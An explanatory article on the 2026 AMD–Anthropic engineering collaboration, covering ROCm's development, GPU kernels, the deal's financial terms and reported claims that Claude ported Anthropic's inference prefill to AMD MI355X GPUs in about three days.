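# Claude in AMD's software development: the AMD–Anthropic engineering collaboration of July 2026

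## What is AMD's GPU software, and why was it behind?

AMD is an American chip designer whose products include the Instinct series of graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres use to train and run AI models. On 22 July 2026, AMD and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude language models, announced a multi-year engineering collaboration. Engineers use Claude to make AI workloads run faster on Instinct GPUs and to speed up development of ROCm, AMD's software for programming them. The collaboration came with a deal to supply Anthropic with AMD chips.

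A GPU does many simple calculations at once. This suits language models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, but only if software divides the work well. AMD's *What is ROCm?* defines ROCm as an open software stack for GPU computing, with compilers, maths libraries and tools for running and measuring programs. AMD released version 1.0, mainly for scientific computing, in April 2016 and version 10.2.0 in November 2026. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has an older and much more widely used counterpart called CUDA. For years, critics of AMD's AI chips complained more about ROCm than about the hardware.

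### From a request down to the chip

When someone sends a question to a language model running on AMD hardware, the text first reaches a serving engine, the program that runs the model for many users at once. The engine splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), groups requests from different users into batches, and tracks each answer's progress. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source engines that run on both Nvidia and AMD chips. AMD also develops its own engine, ATOM.

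The engine is built on PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. A PyTorch model is a series of operations, such as "multiply these two matrices" or "normalise this row", and it doesn't specify how a particular chip should carry them out. Each operation is done by a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. ROCm comes with libraries of kernels. hipBLASLt holds kernels for matrix multiplication. AITER holds a wider set for language models, including kernels for attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. AMD describes AITER as the default source of kernels for running language models on its GPUs. Composable Kernel is a C++ toolkit for writing new kernels. When a model is too big for one GPU, the RCCL library moves data between several.

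Programmers write many of these kernels in HIP, a C++ language for AMD GPUs with an interface modelled on CUDA's. They write others in Triton, a Python-based language that works on both companies' chips. A compiler then translates the code into instructions for a particular GPU. AMD's compiler is its own branch of LLVM, an open-source compiler project. At the bottom, a runtime puts the compiled kernel in a queue, and the driver, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware, gives it access to the chip. The GPU runs a long series of kernels this way for every token of the answer.

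Nearly every layer has an Nvidia twin:

| Layer | On AMD chips | On Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Matrix multiplication | hipBLASLt, rocBLAS | cuBLASLt, cuBLAS |
| Kernels for language models | AITER | FlashInfer, FlashAttention |
| Toolkit for writing kernels | Composable Kernel | CUTLASS |
| Communication between GPUs | RCCL | NCCL |
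| Programming language | HIP | CUDA C++ |
| Compiler | AMD's branch of LLVM | NVCC |
| Runtime and driver | ROCr, amdgpu | CUDA runtime and driver |

AMD's software resembles Nvidia's partly because some of it is copied. RCCL, for instance, is a modified copy of Nvidia's NCCL, so AMD has to merge each new version of NCCL into it. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* reports one such update, from NCCL 2.28.3 to 2.30.4, as part of an effort to close the remaining gaps.

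With this many layers, a fault in how they connect can undo good work elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found an example in the summer of 2024. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) describes two PyTorch commands that request the same matrix multiplication. On the MI300X, AMD's data-centre GPU of late 2023, one command used hipBLASLt. The other, which most people's models use, went to the older rocBLAS, which AMD had not optimised for that chip. Both gave correct answers, but the second was much slower. AMD fixed the problem after SemiAnalysis filed bug reports.

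### What a kernel does, and why it travels badly

A GPU might multiply two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. To get the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product, it multiplies each number in row *i* of A by the corresponding number in column *j* of B and adds the 4,096 results.

A naive kernel assigns each entry to its own thread, the smallest unit of work on a GPU. The thread fetches a whole row and a whole column, 8,192 numbers in total, from the GPU's main memory, which is the slow part of the chip. Computing all 16.8 million entries takes about 137 billion fetches, nearly all of them repeats.

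A tiled kernel divides the product into squares of, say, 256 by 256 entries and gives each square to one compute unit, a block of circuits with its own small, fast memory. The unit loads the 256 rows and 256 columns it needs piece by piece into that memory, where all its threads can share them. The unit uses each number it fetches for 256 entries, so traffic from main memory falls by a factor of 256. The product has 16 × 16 = 256 tiles and the MI300X has 304 compute units, so most of the chip is busy.

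That result depends on the shape of the matrices. When a model writes an answer for a single user, matrix A shrinks to one row. In one of the multiplications in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, spread over eight GPUs, the product is then a single row of 2,304 entries. Tiles 256 wide would divide it into nine pieces, leaving 295 compute units idle. Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300* (2025), from a joint project with AMD, shows how to use more of them by splitting each long sum into parts, giving the parts to different compute units, and adding the partial sums at the end. With this and other optimizations, the new kernel took 11.7 microseconds, compared with 14.9 for the one from AMD's library. At 32 rows, the new kernel was very slightly slower than the library's.

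Changing the chip causes more problems for a kernel than changing the shape. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford project on fast AMD kernels, lists what a kernel writer used to Nvidia will miss on AMD's MI300 and MI350 generations. The AMD chips have no dedicated circuits for copying blocks of data into fast memory while the arithmetic continues. Their fast memory is smaller, and the processor consists of several chiplets, where Nvidia's design is more unified. Threads also run in lockstep groups of 64, compared with 32 on Nvidia's chips. A kernel that uses a missing feature will not run, and one that assumes the wrong group size or memory size may run slowly or return wrong numbers.

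Hu and colleagues found that the idea of tiles carries over well to AMD, but the memory patterns and scheduling need to be redone. One standard Nvidia technique, in which some groups of threads only load data and others only compute, underperformed on the AMD chips they tried. Hugging Face used it on the MI300X for its narrow matrices but didn't report how much it contributed. AMD's own fastest kernels were written in raw assembly, the chip's individual instructions. Few people can write kernels this way, and extending them to new models is slow.

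Some evidence suggests that this need not be so hard, and that portable code can run fast on both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs if someone tunes it. Ringlein (2025), of IBM Research, reported that one set of Triton attention kernels matched a leading Nvidia-only library on Nvidia's H100 for long requests, with about 800 lines of code compared with the library's 70,000. The same kernels were the fastest available on AMD's MI300, after a 5.8-fold speedup in six months. But IBM's team had measured performance extensively to pick the right settings for each situation, and Hu and colleagues found that AMD's Triton kernels tended to be slow even for plain matrix multiplication.

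Nvidia's customers have the same problem when they change generations. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's older Hopper chips ran Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, poorly because nobody had written tuned kernels for that pairing. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes part of the gap between generations to "engineering attention". AMD is about to face a hard version of this problem. Its next GPU, the MI455X, has a different instruction set from the MI355X that Anthropic already uses, and runs threads in groups of 32. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (18 November 2026) still omit the MI455X from the lists of GPUs that can run vLLM and SGLang, although parts of hipBLASLt already support it.

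### Prefill and decode

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it has two phases. In prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt at once, often thousands of tokens, and arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each step has to read the stored results for all the earlier tokens, so decode is limited by how fast data can be read from memory.

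A kernel tuned for either prefill or decode wastes capacity in the other phase, and a busy server has requests in both phases at any moment. vLLM's *Beyond Porting*, which AMD engineers co-wrote, describes seven implementations of attention for AMD GPUs. The recommended one for most models sorts the tokens in each batch and sends prefill and decode work to different kernels. A third route handles prompts the engine has already partly processed.

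The same article gives an example of how a missing kernel can slow a model down. An older implementation had a fast decode kernel that supported only certain attention dimensions. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model, used different ones, so vLLM fell back on a generic kernel, and throughput was 2.7 to 4.4 times lower than with the recommended implementation. AMD ran these tests itself, on requests of uniform size.

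Large operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, which is called disaggregated inference. They can then size each group for its job, but must move the stored results across a network. The speed of any one kernel matters less in this setup than whether the kernels, network libraries and engine work together.

### Automatic tests and coding agents

Large software projects catch faults with continuous integration (CI), which automatically runs a set of tests on every proposed change. vLLM (2026) counts 266 CI jobs across dozens of machine types, most of which run inside the same software package so that differences in set-up do not cause false alarms. A gating test must pass before the project accepts a change. Other tests only report their results, which a busy maintainer can overlook.

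These tests matter to AMD because thousands of people change PyTorch and vLLM, most of them with Nvidia chips in mind. If no gating test runs on an AMD chip, any of them can break the AMD version without noticing. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reports that before December 2024, a year after the MI300X's launch, PyTorch's CI did not include a single one of the chips. With routine speed tests on AMD hardware, the two-command bug would probably not have lasted for months.

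Tests matter for coding agents too. A coding agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools, then plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Anthropic makes one called Claude Code, and OpenAI makes one called Codex. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis uses both for InferenceX, its public benchmark of how fast different chips serve AI models. When a new model comes out, staff start an agent for each combination of chip and engine. The agent fetches the published instructions, writes the connecting code, starts the benchmark and watches it. If the engine crashes, the agent looks for the cause, then either tries a fix and reruns the benchmark or asks a person for help.

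An agent in such a loop can tell whether a fix works only if it has a GPU to run its code on and a reliable test. AMD now offers its own collection of agent tools for ROCm, called ROCm.AI.

### How ROCm fell behind and began to recover

According to Patel and colleagues' *AMD 2.0*, CUDA had about four million developers outside Nvidia by 2025. These developers wrote new methods for CUDA first and reported its bugs first. The researcher Tri Dao published FlashAttention, a much faster way of computing attention, for CUDA, and ROCm took several quarters to get an optimised version. FlashInfer, a library of kernels for serving models, also began on Nvidia chips. AMD's *FlashInfer on ROCm* describes porting the decode kernels first and the prefill kernels in a later release. Engineers told SemiAnalysis that working on AMD's software felt like porting features that Nvidia had built two years earlier.

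ROCm's public reputation reached its low point in December 2024, when the firm published the results of five months of tests of the MI300X. The chip's advertised speed was 1,307 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, compared with 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. In matrix multiplications taken from real training work, Patel and colleagues measured about 620 trillion for the AMD chip and 720 trillion for the H100, or 47% and 73% of their advertised speeds. Even reaching 620 trillion required a special software build that an AMD engineer had put together by hand and that took around five hours to compile.

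Just before publication, AMD sent the firm an unfinished development build of its software. With that build, the MI300X beat the H100 on two tests based on Llama models using the same hardware as before, which was the strongest sign that software was to blame. But almost no customers would have been running that build, and the chip still lost on a smaller model.

In its 2024 article, SemiAnalysis said AMD had a chance of competing in training if AMD's leaders put more into software and testing, though it later summed up its position at the time more harshly, as a "0% chance" of AMD closing the gap. Microsoft had bought the MI300X but skipped the next two models, which Shan and colleagues attributed to unreliable memory chips as well as poor software.

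AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, contacted SemiAnalysis within hours of publication, and its analysts explained their findings to her on a call the next morning. By April 2025 AMD had added MI300X chips to PyTorch's automated testing system (CI), set up a team to work with outside developers, and publicly admitted that its software had far more bugs than Nvidia's. In a follow-up article, SemiAnalysis now gave AMD a real chance and thought its next generation of hardware could compete from the second half of 2026. It still had many complaints, including that AMD passed 77% of cases on one PyTorch compilation test, compared with over 90% for Nvidia, and had less than a twentieth as many GPUs as Nvidia for its own development.

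AMD's software improved after that, but unevenly. In November 2025, Hu and colleagues found that the AITER and PyTorch kernels for one attention calculation used in training reached only 30% and 24% of the best speed achieved on the MI355X. In January 2026, AMD announced that ROCm had become a "first-class platform" in vLLM. AMD's first public recipe for disaggregated inference with a model's parts spread across many GPUs also appeared that month, but developers on CUDA had had this since early 2024. AMD's optimisations often worked individually but failed when combined. Until March 2026, the DeepSeek-R1 model scored close to zero on a school mathematics test with one combination enabled, compared with over 95% without it.

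By 25 July 2026, three days after the announcement with Anthropic, Shan and colleagues had raised their estimate to "a great chance of success", provided AMD dealt with two risks. One was slow production of Helios, which joins 72 MI455X GPUs in a single rack and is hard to assemble because of its dense cabling. The other was a lack of stable machines for AMD's developers and automated tests.

This is the analysts' judgement, not a measurement. They have a stake in it, since they advise AMD's leadership, file more ROCm bug reports than anyone else by their own count, and credit their articles with part of the change. But they have criticised AMD harshly when their tests went badly, and they publish much of their data. The firm's follow-up benchmark in August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), had mixed results for AMD. On the Kimi K3 model, the MI355X with AMD's own engine beat a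 newer Nvidia rack system over part of the range. On GLM 5.3 with the open-source SGLang engine, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls that result "a snapshot, not a verdict" because AMD's software was changing so quickly.

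## What did AMD and Anthropic agree in July 2026?

AMD announced the deal in a press release with a headline about Anthropic deploying up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next GPUs. The software collaboration takes up three sentences in the fourth paragraph, introduced by "In addition". The release quotes Lisa Su of AMD and Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, but neither mentions using Claude to write AMD's software.

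### The three software promises

AMD wrote that it and Anthropic were starting a "multiyear engineering collaboration to use Claude to accelerate AMD software development". "The teams", presumably from both companies, will use Claude to optimise workloads for Instinct GPUs and speed up ROCm development. AMD will also "broadly adopt" Claude across its own engineering and product development teams. These commitments differ in who does the work, what code it involves and which companies benefit.

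A workload is a whole job, such as serving a model to millions of users. To optimise one for Instinct GPUs, engineers look for whatever slows it down, such as a kernel that doesn't suit the model's matrix sizes or the way the serving engine groups requests. AMD didn't specify whose workloads the teams would work on, but Brown said Anthropic was securing AMD capacity and "optimizing it for training and serving Claude", which suggests that Anthropic's own workloads come first.

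Some of this work was already under way, as Anthropic had used Claude to get its models running on MI355X GPUs. Anthropic was also an important AMD customer before this was publicly known. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* reports that SemiAnalysis had found a configuration file in an AMD senior director's public code repository three days before the announcement. The file listed Anthropic as a customer with 30 "priority boost" points, the maximum and the same number as Meta.

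Anthropic benefits most directly from faster workloads, because it gets more answers out of each chip it pays for. AMD benefits if Anthropic takes the second gigawatt because of good results. Other AMD customers benefit only if Anthropic shares the code, and even then a kernel tuned to the exact dimensions of a Claude model may not help them much.

ROCm is different because AMD owns it and publishes most of it. Anyone who installs the next version gets the improvements, including Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Meta. For example, one fix for the matrix multiplication bug that SemiAnalysis found in 2024 helped everyone whose PyTorch models had been using the slow library. AMD has the most to gain from such fixes, but Anthropic still has a reason to help with them. If it kept them private, its engineers would have to reapply and retest them with each new ROCm release.

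AMD didn't explain how the two companies would divide the ROCm work. Anthropic's engineers might send AMD finished patches, or AMD's engineers might do nearly everything, using Claude Code with some advice from Anthropic. The wording fits both arrangements, though the second would look much like an ordinary software purchase with good customer support.

By adopting Claude in its own teams, AMD becomes Anthropic's customer. The promise goes well beyond GPU software, since AMD's engineers also design processors, networking equipment and chips for robots. AMD gets whatever time Claude saves its engineers, and Anthropic gets revenue and a well-known customer in a technically demanding industry. The word "broadly" doesn't commit AMD to a specific number of users or amount of spending.

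The arrangement is not exclusive. The next day, AMD repeated the three promises in almost the same words in a release about its new products. In the same release, AMD introduced ROCm.AI, which supports OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor as well as Claude. AMD also described joint design work with Meta and a partnership with OpenAI to optimise "the full AI stack, from silicon to software", partly through Triton. If ROCm improves quickly after July 2026, Claude will therefore be only one of several possible reasons.

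### The commercial terms

Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X GPUs in Helios racks, together with AMD's processors, networking and ROCm. The gigawatts measure electrical power, the industry's usual way of sizing large computing projects. Deployment of the first gigawatt is due to begin in the first half of 2027, but AMD gave no date for completing it or for starting the second. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's shares. Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) reported that the investment depended on deployment milestones, a condition that AMD's release doesn't mention.

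In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, by contrast, AMD offered a stake in itself. OpenAI received warrants to buy up to roughly 10% of AMD for a cent a share if it meets purchase milestones and AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

OpenAI is also due to receive Helios before Anthropic. It expects to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter of 2026, so AMD needs working software for the MI455X before Anthropic's deployment begins. Anthropic will use some of that same software in 2027.

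### What the companies did not disclose

In the July announcement, AMD and Anthropic did not give:

- the length of the collaboration in years, or the conditions under which either company could end it
- the number of engineers each company would assign
- the budget, including what AMD pays for Claude and whether the chip deal affects the price
- the Claude models that AMD's engineers would use, and whether these include any that Anthropic hasn't released
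- any target, such as more tokens per GPU or fewer days to support a new model
- a baseline for judging whether Claude has "accelerated" anything
- the ownership and licensing of the code, or whether Anthropic may train future models on AMD's code and its engineers' sessions with Claude
- the rules on giving Claude access to confidential documents about AMD's chips
- any plan to report results.

The missing baseline is probably the most serious gap for outsiders judging the collaboration. ROCm was already improving before July 2026. If AMD announces in 2027 that it now fixes ROCm bugs twice as fast, outsiders would need to know how fast it fixed them in early 2026, and what else it had changed since, before crediting Claude. AMD could publish such figures later, but it could then choose the measure that had improved most.

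Access to AMD's internal documents could affect how useful Claude is. A kernel writer needs to know which instructions the chip has, how large each memory is and how long operations take. An agent can learn some of this from public manuals and by running tests, but for a new chip like the MI455X the best information may be in the internal documents. AMD has reason to be careful with them because Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's engineers could in principle learn AMD's plans while working with those competitors. Companies can handle this with separate teams and restricted accounts, but AMD and Anthropic didn't describe any such arrangement in the announcement.

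Licensing is probably simple for ROCm, where AMD can release Claude's changes on the same terms as the surrounding code. It's less clear for code written for Anthropic's workloads. If AMD engineers help write a fast kernel for Claude, Anthropic may want to keep it private, while AMD may want to put it in its public AITER library. The announcement doesn't cover this, though the agreement itself may well do so.

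### What later filings added

AMD listed the deal among recent highlights in its financial results for the second quarter of 2026. The entry repeats the 2 gigawatts and the multiyear collaboration but adds no terms.

Anthropic's stock market listing produced more information, mainly about AMD's investment. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 with 33 exhibits, many of them contracts. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the financing agreements are with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and none is with AMD. Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets on which some of Google's money depends, so a published AMD contract might also have revealed little about targets.

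An amended filing of 10 November listed AMD as one of seven companies that would buy shares privately when Anthropic went public. AMD's purchase of about $2.5 billion was part of the July pledge of up to $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). The sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the seven buyers had paid about $26.0 billion in total, at $83 a share. At that price, AMD bought about 30 million shares.

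The final prospectus confirmed Reuters' report about milestones and showed how the early payment affects them. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that AMD had agreed to buy shares as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached specified points. The $2.5 billion now counts against that commitment dollar for dollar, so AMD owes nothing more until the milestones reached would have released more than that amount. If they would have released $3 billion, for example, AMD owes another $500 million. Anthropic received half of the maximum investment before the first Helios deployment was due to begin, and only the other half still depends on progress with the chips.

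AMD's shares give it almost no say in how Anthropic is run. They are Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners" and have no vote except where the law requires one. AMD can't use its shares to make Anthropic favour AMD chips. Supply and financing contracts can give a company other kinds of influence, though Zinner notes that having such rights in a contract doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

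### What each company stands to gain

AMD is now Anthropic's supplier, customer and shareholder. The server sales matter far more to AMD than the shares. Reuters put the value of the servers at tens of billions of dollars. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a $2.5 billion stake is about 0.26 per cent of the company. Even a large rise in Anthropic's share price would be worth far less to AMD than an order for a second gigawatt.

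Reuters called the agreement a "circular deal", meaning one in which a chipmaker invests in a company that buys its chips. The worry is that such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because the seller is partly paying for its own sales. AMD's money could return to it this way, since Anthropic plans to spend some of its listing proceeds on computing. But Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale together. AMD supplied only about 2% of that, so Anthropic could buy a lot of AMD chips without AMD's money.

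Anthropic plans to own some of the AMD chips and rent the rest through cloud companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *AMD signed Anthropic as its next major AI chip customer* (Tolomia, 2026). The newspaper also reported that AMD was negotiating to guarantee Anthropic's future data-centre leases, which would require AMD to cover the rent if Anthropic stopped paying. AMD would then have a direct financial interest in Anthropic's survival, as well as in its orders.

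Both companies have good reasons to make the software work. Slow kernels would waste Anthropic's money on every chip it runs. AMD still has to compete for Anthropic's workloads after signing the deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that Anthropic can move workloads between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips according to price and performance. If Claude models run badly on the MI455X, Anthropic can give the AMD machines less valuable work and stop short of the full 2 gigawatts.

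Their incentives to report the results fairly are weaker. AMD wants other buyers to believe that its software no longer holds its chips back. Anthropic wants to sell Claude to engineering companies, and a chip designer using it to improve low-level GPU code is an excellent advertisement. Both would benefit from publishing a success, and neither has much reason to publicise a failure. Anthropic may also keep some successes secret, because a cheaper way of serving its models is an advantage over its competitors. The published results may therefore differ a good deal from what the collaboration achieves, though it's hard to know in which direction.

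AMD's release of 23 July shows why the details of such claims matter. AMD advertised up to 30% more tokens per dollar from Helios than from Nvidia's competing rack. According to a footnote, AMD based this figure on its own estimates of speed on one model and on projected hourly prices. AMD also wrote that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled" on the MI455X and "seeing great results", but its ROCm release notes of November still omitted the chip from the lists for vLLM and SGLang. AMD's engineers may well have had both engines running in July without having a supported release that customers could install.

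## How did Claude get Anthropic's models running on AMD chips?

The most concrete result the two companies have reported predates their collaboration. At AMD's Advancing AI event in San Francisco on 23 July 2026, the day after the announcement, Tom Brown described how Anthropic had tried AMD's hardware before committing to it. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), one engineer connected Claude to a rack of MI355X GPUs, told it to bring up the machine, and left for the weekend. A graph showed the speed of Anthropic's leading model on the rack "just going up and up and up over the weekend". Lisa Su said AMD had offered engineering help and Anthropic had declined it.

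Bring-up is the work of getting a model to run correctly, and then fast, on hardware new to it. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that AMD supplied the rack and that Anthropic's team had expected "a big project".

The reports differ on who the engineer was. Fierce Network and 李 don't name the person, but Shan and colleagues wrote that Brown did it himself, using "/goal", a command that gives Claude an objective to keep working towards. Brown may have told the story loosely, or the analysts may have shortened it. In every version one person started the job, so the disagreement matters little for judging Claude. But it shows that the evidence is thin, since it consists of a few sentences spoken on stage that reporters didn't all understand the same way.

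None of these reports gives the scale of the graph, and a curve can climb steeply if the first version was very poor. An agent would produce a steep curve without writing anything new if it began with a slow generic kernel, like the one vLLM fell back on for Qwen3-235B, and then switched to the one AMD recommends.

### The November account

Anthropic gave more detail in its IPO presentations to investors, which began on 10 November, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal* (2026). Brown told investors that Anthropic had begun working with AMD GPUs that year and had used its Mythos model to handle the move. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026), Brown said Mythos got Claude running on AMD in three days "with basically no human intervention" and wrote or ported nearly all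 the kernels.

According to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the slides named the model as Claude Mythos Preview and compared the three days with 6 to 12 months for the traditional approach. Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (2026) used the upper end of that range, "up to 12 months", as did many headlines.

A note in the slides limited the three-day claim to getting prompt processing, or prefill, for one Anthropic model to a useful level of performance on MI355X GPUs. The three days did not cover training, the rest of inference or all of the tuning. They left out decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, so "Claude running on AMD" is a generous description. The note is probably worded more carefully than Brown's sentence because investors can sue over misleading statements in a share sale.

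Anthropic hasn't said whether this was the weekend that Brown described in July, but it probably was. Both accounts involve the same chip, one AI model working almost alone, and a period of about three days. But Shan and colleagues wrote that Claude brought up Anthropic's "internal Claude inference stack", which sounds like more than prefill. Their description may be less precise than the one in the slides.

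If it was the same episode, the choice of model helps to date it. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a web summary of the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview on 7 April, gives 24 February as the date when Anthropic began using an early version internally. The weekend would then fall between late February and late July. 李 would also have overstated the result in July by writing that Claude had completed the full adaptation and tuning of Anthropic's model for AMD's platform.

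### What a bring-up involves

Neither the keynote nor the investor presentation described what Claude did hour by hour. A bring-up normally has six parts, though engineers often have to go back to an earlier one.

**Loading the weights.** The serving engine has to load a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, into the GPUs' memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open model, has 284 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 284 of an MI355X's 288 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for the stored results of users' requests. Engineers therefore split such a model over several GPUs. They also have to check number formats. The MI300X uses a variant of a common 8-bit format in which the same bits stand for half the value they have on Nvidia's chips. An engine that copied the weights without correcting for this would load them at half their intended values. AMD adopted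 the common format for the MI355X.

**Replacing missing kernels.** The engineers then run the model and see which operations fail. AMD's libraries cover many of them, but unusual model designs cause problems. AMD's *Enabling DeepSeek-V4-Flash Training on AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs* lists three such features in that model: its 43 layers mix three kinds of attention, the connections between layers are more complicated than usual, and the model chooses among 256 "expert" sub-networks for each token. Each broke an assumption in the standard training software. AMD's engineers could read DeepSeek's published design, but Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret. If Claude models have similar features, nobody outside Anthropic can prepare kernels for them without its help.

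At this stage a slow generic kernel will do. It lets the rest of the model run, and someone can replace it later.

**Matching the outputs.** To check that the model works correctly on the new chip, the team runs the same inputs through it on both that chip and one where it already works, then compares the results layer by layer. They are rarely identical, because chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

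A fast kernel for a different chip usually changes this order, so the team has to decide how large a difference to accept. Correct kernels fail the test if the limit is too strict, but if it is too loose, the test misses errors that can build up over dozens of layers. The team also has to test the whole model, because kernels that pass separately may fail together, as AMD's optimisations did with DeepSeek-R1.

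Anthropic already ran its models on other companies' chips, so Claude could have had correct answers to compare with at every layer.

**Connecting the GPUs.** GPUs that share a model have to exchange partial results many times for every token. If one waits for data that another never sends, the whole group hangs. In MI355X systems, eight GPUs have direct links to one another, and larger groups communicate over a network. A model that fits on eight GPUs doesn't need the network, which removes much of the difficulty. Anthropic hasn't said how many GPUs its model used.

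In **tuning**, the team measures how long each part takes, improves the slowest part and measures again. It might write a better kernel, combine two kernels into one, or change how the engine groups requests. Brown's graph showed this stage.

To be reliable, a service has to run for months on many machines, handling requests of every length and occasional hardware failures. Short tests often miss rare bugs. If a bug occurs once in a million requests, a weekend test of 100,000 requests on one rack has about a 10% chance of triggering it, while a service handling ten million requests a day would hit it about ten times a day.

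The two accounts give information on only some of this:

| Part of the bring-up | July keynote | November presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the weights | Implied | Implied |
| Replacing kernels | No details | Claude wrote or ported nearly all, for prefill |
| Matching the outputs | No details | No details |
| Connecting the GPUs | No details | No details |
| Tuning | Speed rose over the weekend; no figures | "Useful" performance; no figures |
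| Reliability in production | No details | No details |

The most awkward omission is information about the outputs, because a kernel that skips part of the calculation can also make the graph go up. Anthropic's engineers presumably checked the outputs, since they are unlikely to have called a model useful if it produced nonsense. But they haven't published the size of the numerical differences or a benchmark score from the AMD rack.

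Prefill on its own can still be valuable. In disaggregated inference, Anthropic could use AMD machines to process the prompts and other machines to generate the answers. This would suit coding agents, which often process far more text than they generate. The AMD machines would have to pass on their stored results in a form the others could use, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it divides the work this way. Tom's Hardware described Anthropic on 22 July as already using MI355X GPUs, which could mean anything from internal tests to serving customers.

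### What the 12 months measure

The 6 to 12 months and the three days describe different jobs, so the speedup they imply, roughly 60 to 120 times, isn't a like-for-like comparison. 快科技 describes 6 to 12 months as the usual time for dozens of engineers to adopt a new AI chip platform, which would normally include decode and perhaps also training and preparation for production. Anthropic hasn't said how long its engineers would have needed for prefill alone, for one model.

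The gain is still large after a rough correction. If prefill for one model made up a quarter of such a project, the human team would have needed six weeks to three months for that part, and Claude would have been about 15 to 30 times faster. The quarter is a guess, and the true share might be considerably smaller, because much of the work of adopting a platform isn't specific to any one model.

It's also unclear whether the 6 to 12 months come from Anthropic's records or from a general impression of the industry. Anthropic does have relevant experience. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, mentions several types of chip and the custom software layers and compilers that get the most out of them. But if the figure comes from Anthropic's earlier moves to Google's and Amazon's chips, it is probably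 too high for a move to AMD. Those chips are not GPUs and need quite different programming, whereas AMD modelled HIP on CUDA. Each move also tends to leave a company's code less dependent on any one chip. A human team starting on AMD in 2026 might well have finished in less than six months.

For another comparison, AMD's *Efficient MiniMax-M3 Inference on AMD Instinct GPUs with ATOM and ATOMesh* describes how the MI355X took the lead over Nvidia's chips on the public InferenceX benchmark within days of that open model's launch, before Nvidia caught up. So a few days can be enough to get a new model running fast on this chip if the engine and most of the kernels already exist, as AMD's ATOM engine and AITER library did. AMD may also have seen the model before launch, and its engineers may have used coding agents, so this isn't a clean measure of how fast people can do this work on their own.

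Claude's task was harder than the MiniMax work because it had to move Anthropic's private software to a type of GPU that the company had only just begun to use, but easier because it only had to handle prefill. The MiniMax example makes three days look less surprising, but it doesn't show that Claude's work was routine, because AMD's engineers in that case started with software that AMD had spent years developing for its own chips.

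### Speed, human help and existing code

"Useful" is hard to interpret without a speed. It could mean that the AMD rack matched Anthropic's Nvidia machines, or that it ran at half their speed but was cheap enough to make up for it. A proper comparison would give the number of prompt tokens each chip processes per second with the same model, prompt lengths and limit on waiting time. Dividing that number by each chip's hourly cost would show which was the better value.

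Anthropic's order is indirect evidence that the rack performed reasonably well. Anthropic tested the hardware before ordering, and very slow results would probably have ended the talks. But Anthropic also cared about price and supply, AMD was offering an investment, and the order was for a different chip.

The accounts agree that one person started the work and that AMD's engineers were not involved. The phrase "basically no human intervention" allows for an occasional correction, and it describes only the three days themselves. Someone had to set up the rack, give Claude access to Anthropic's code, and provide or approve the tests. Afterwards, engineers would normally review the kernels before using them for customers' requests. Anthropic hasn't said how long any of this took, how much computing Claude used, or whether earlier attempts had failed.

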